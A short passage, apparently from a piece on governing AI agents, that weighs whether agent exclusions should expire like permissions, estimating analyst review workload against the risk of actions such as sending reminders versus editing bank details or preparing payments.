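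Exclusions can also expire, like permissions. If each of those 1,200 new exclusions a year lapsed after six months, somebody would have to reconsider about five every working day, even if none needed a second renewal. Reconsidering an exclusion is probably a waste of an analyst's time if it only lets an agent send another 50 reminders, but calling the owner again twice a year is little work if it lets the agent edit bank details or prepare payments.
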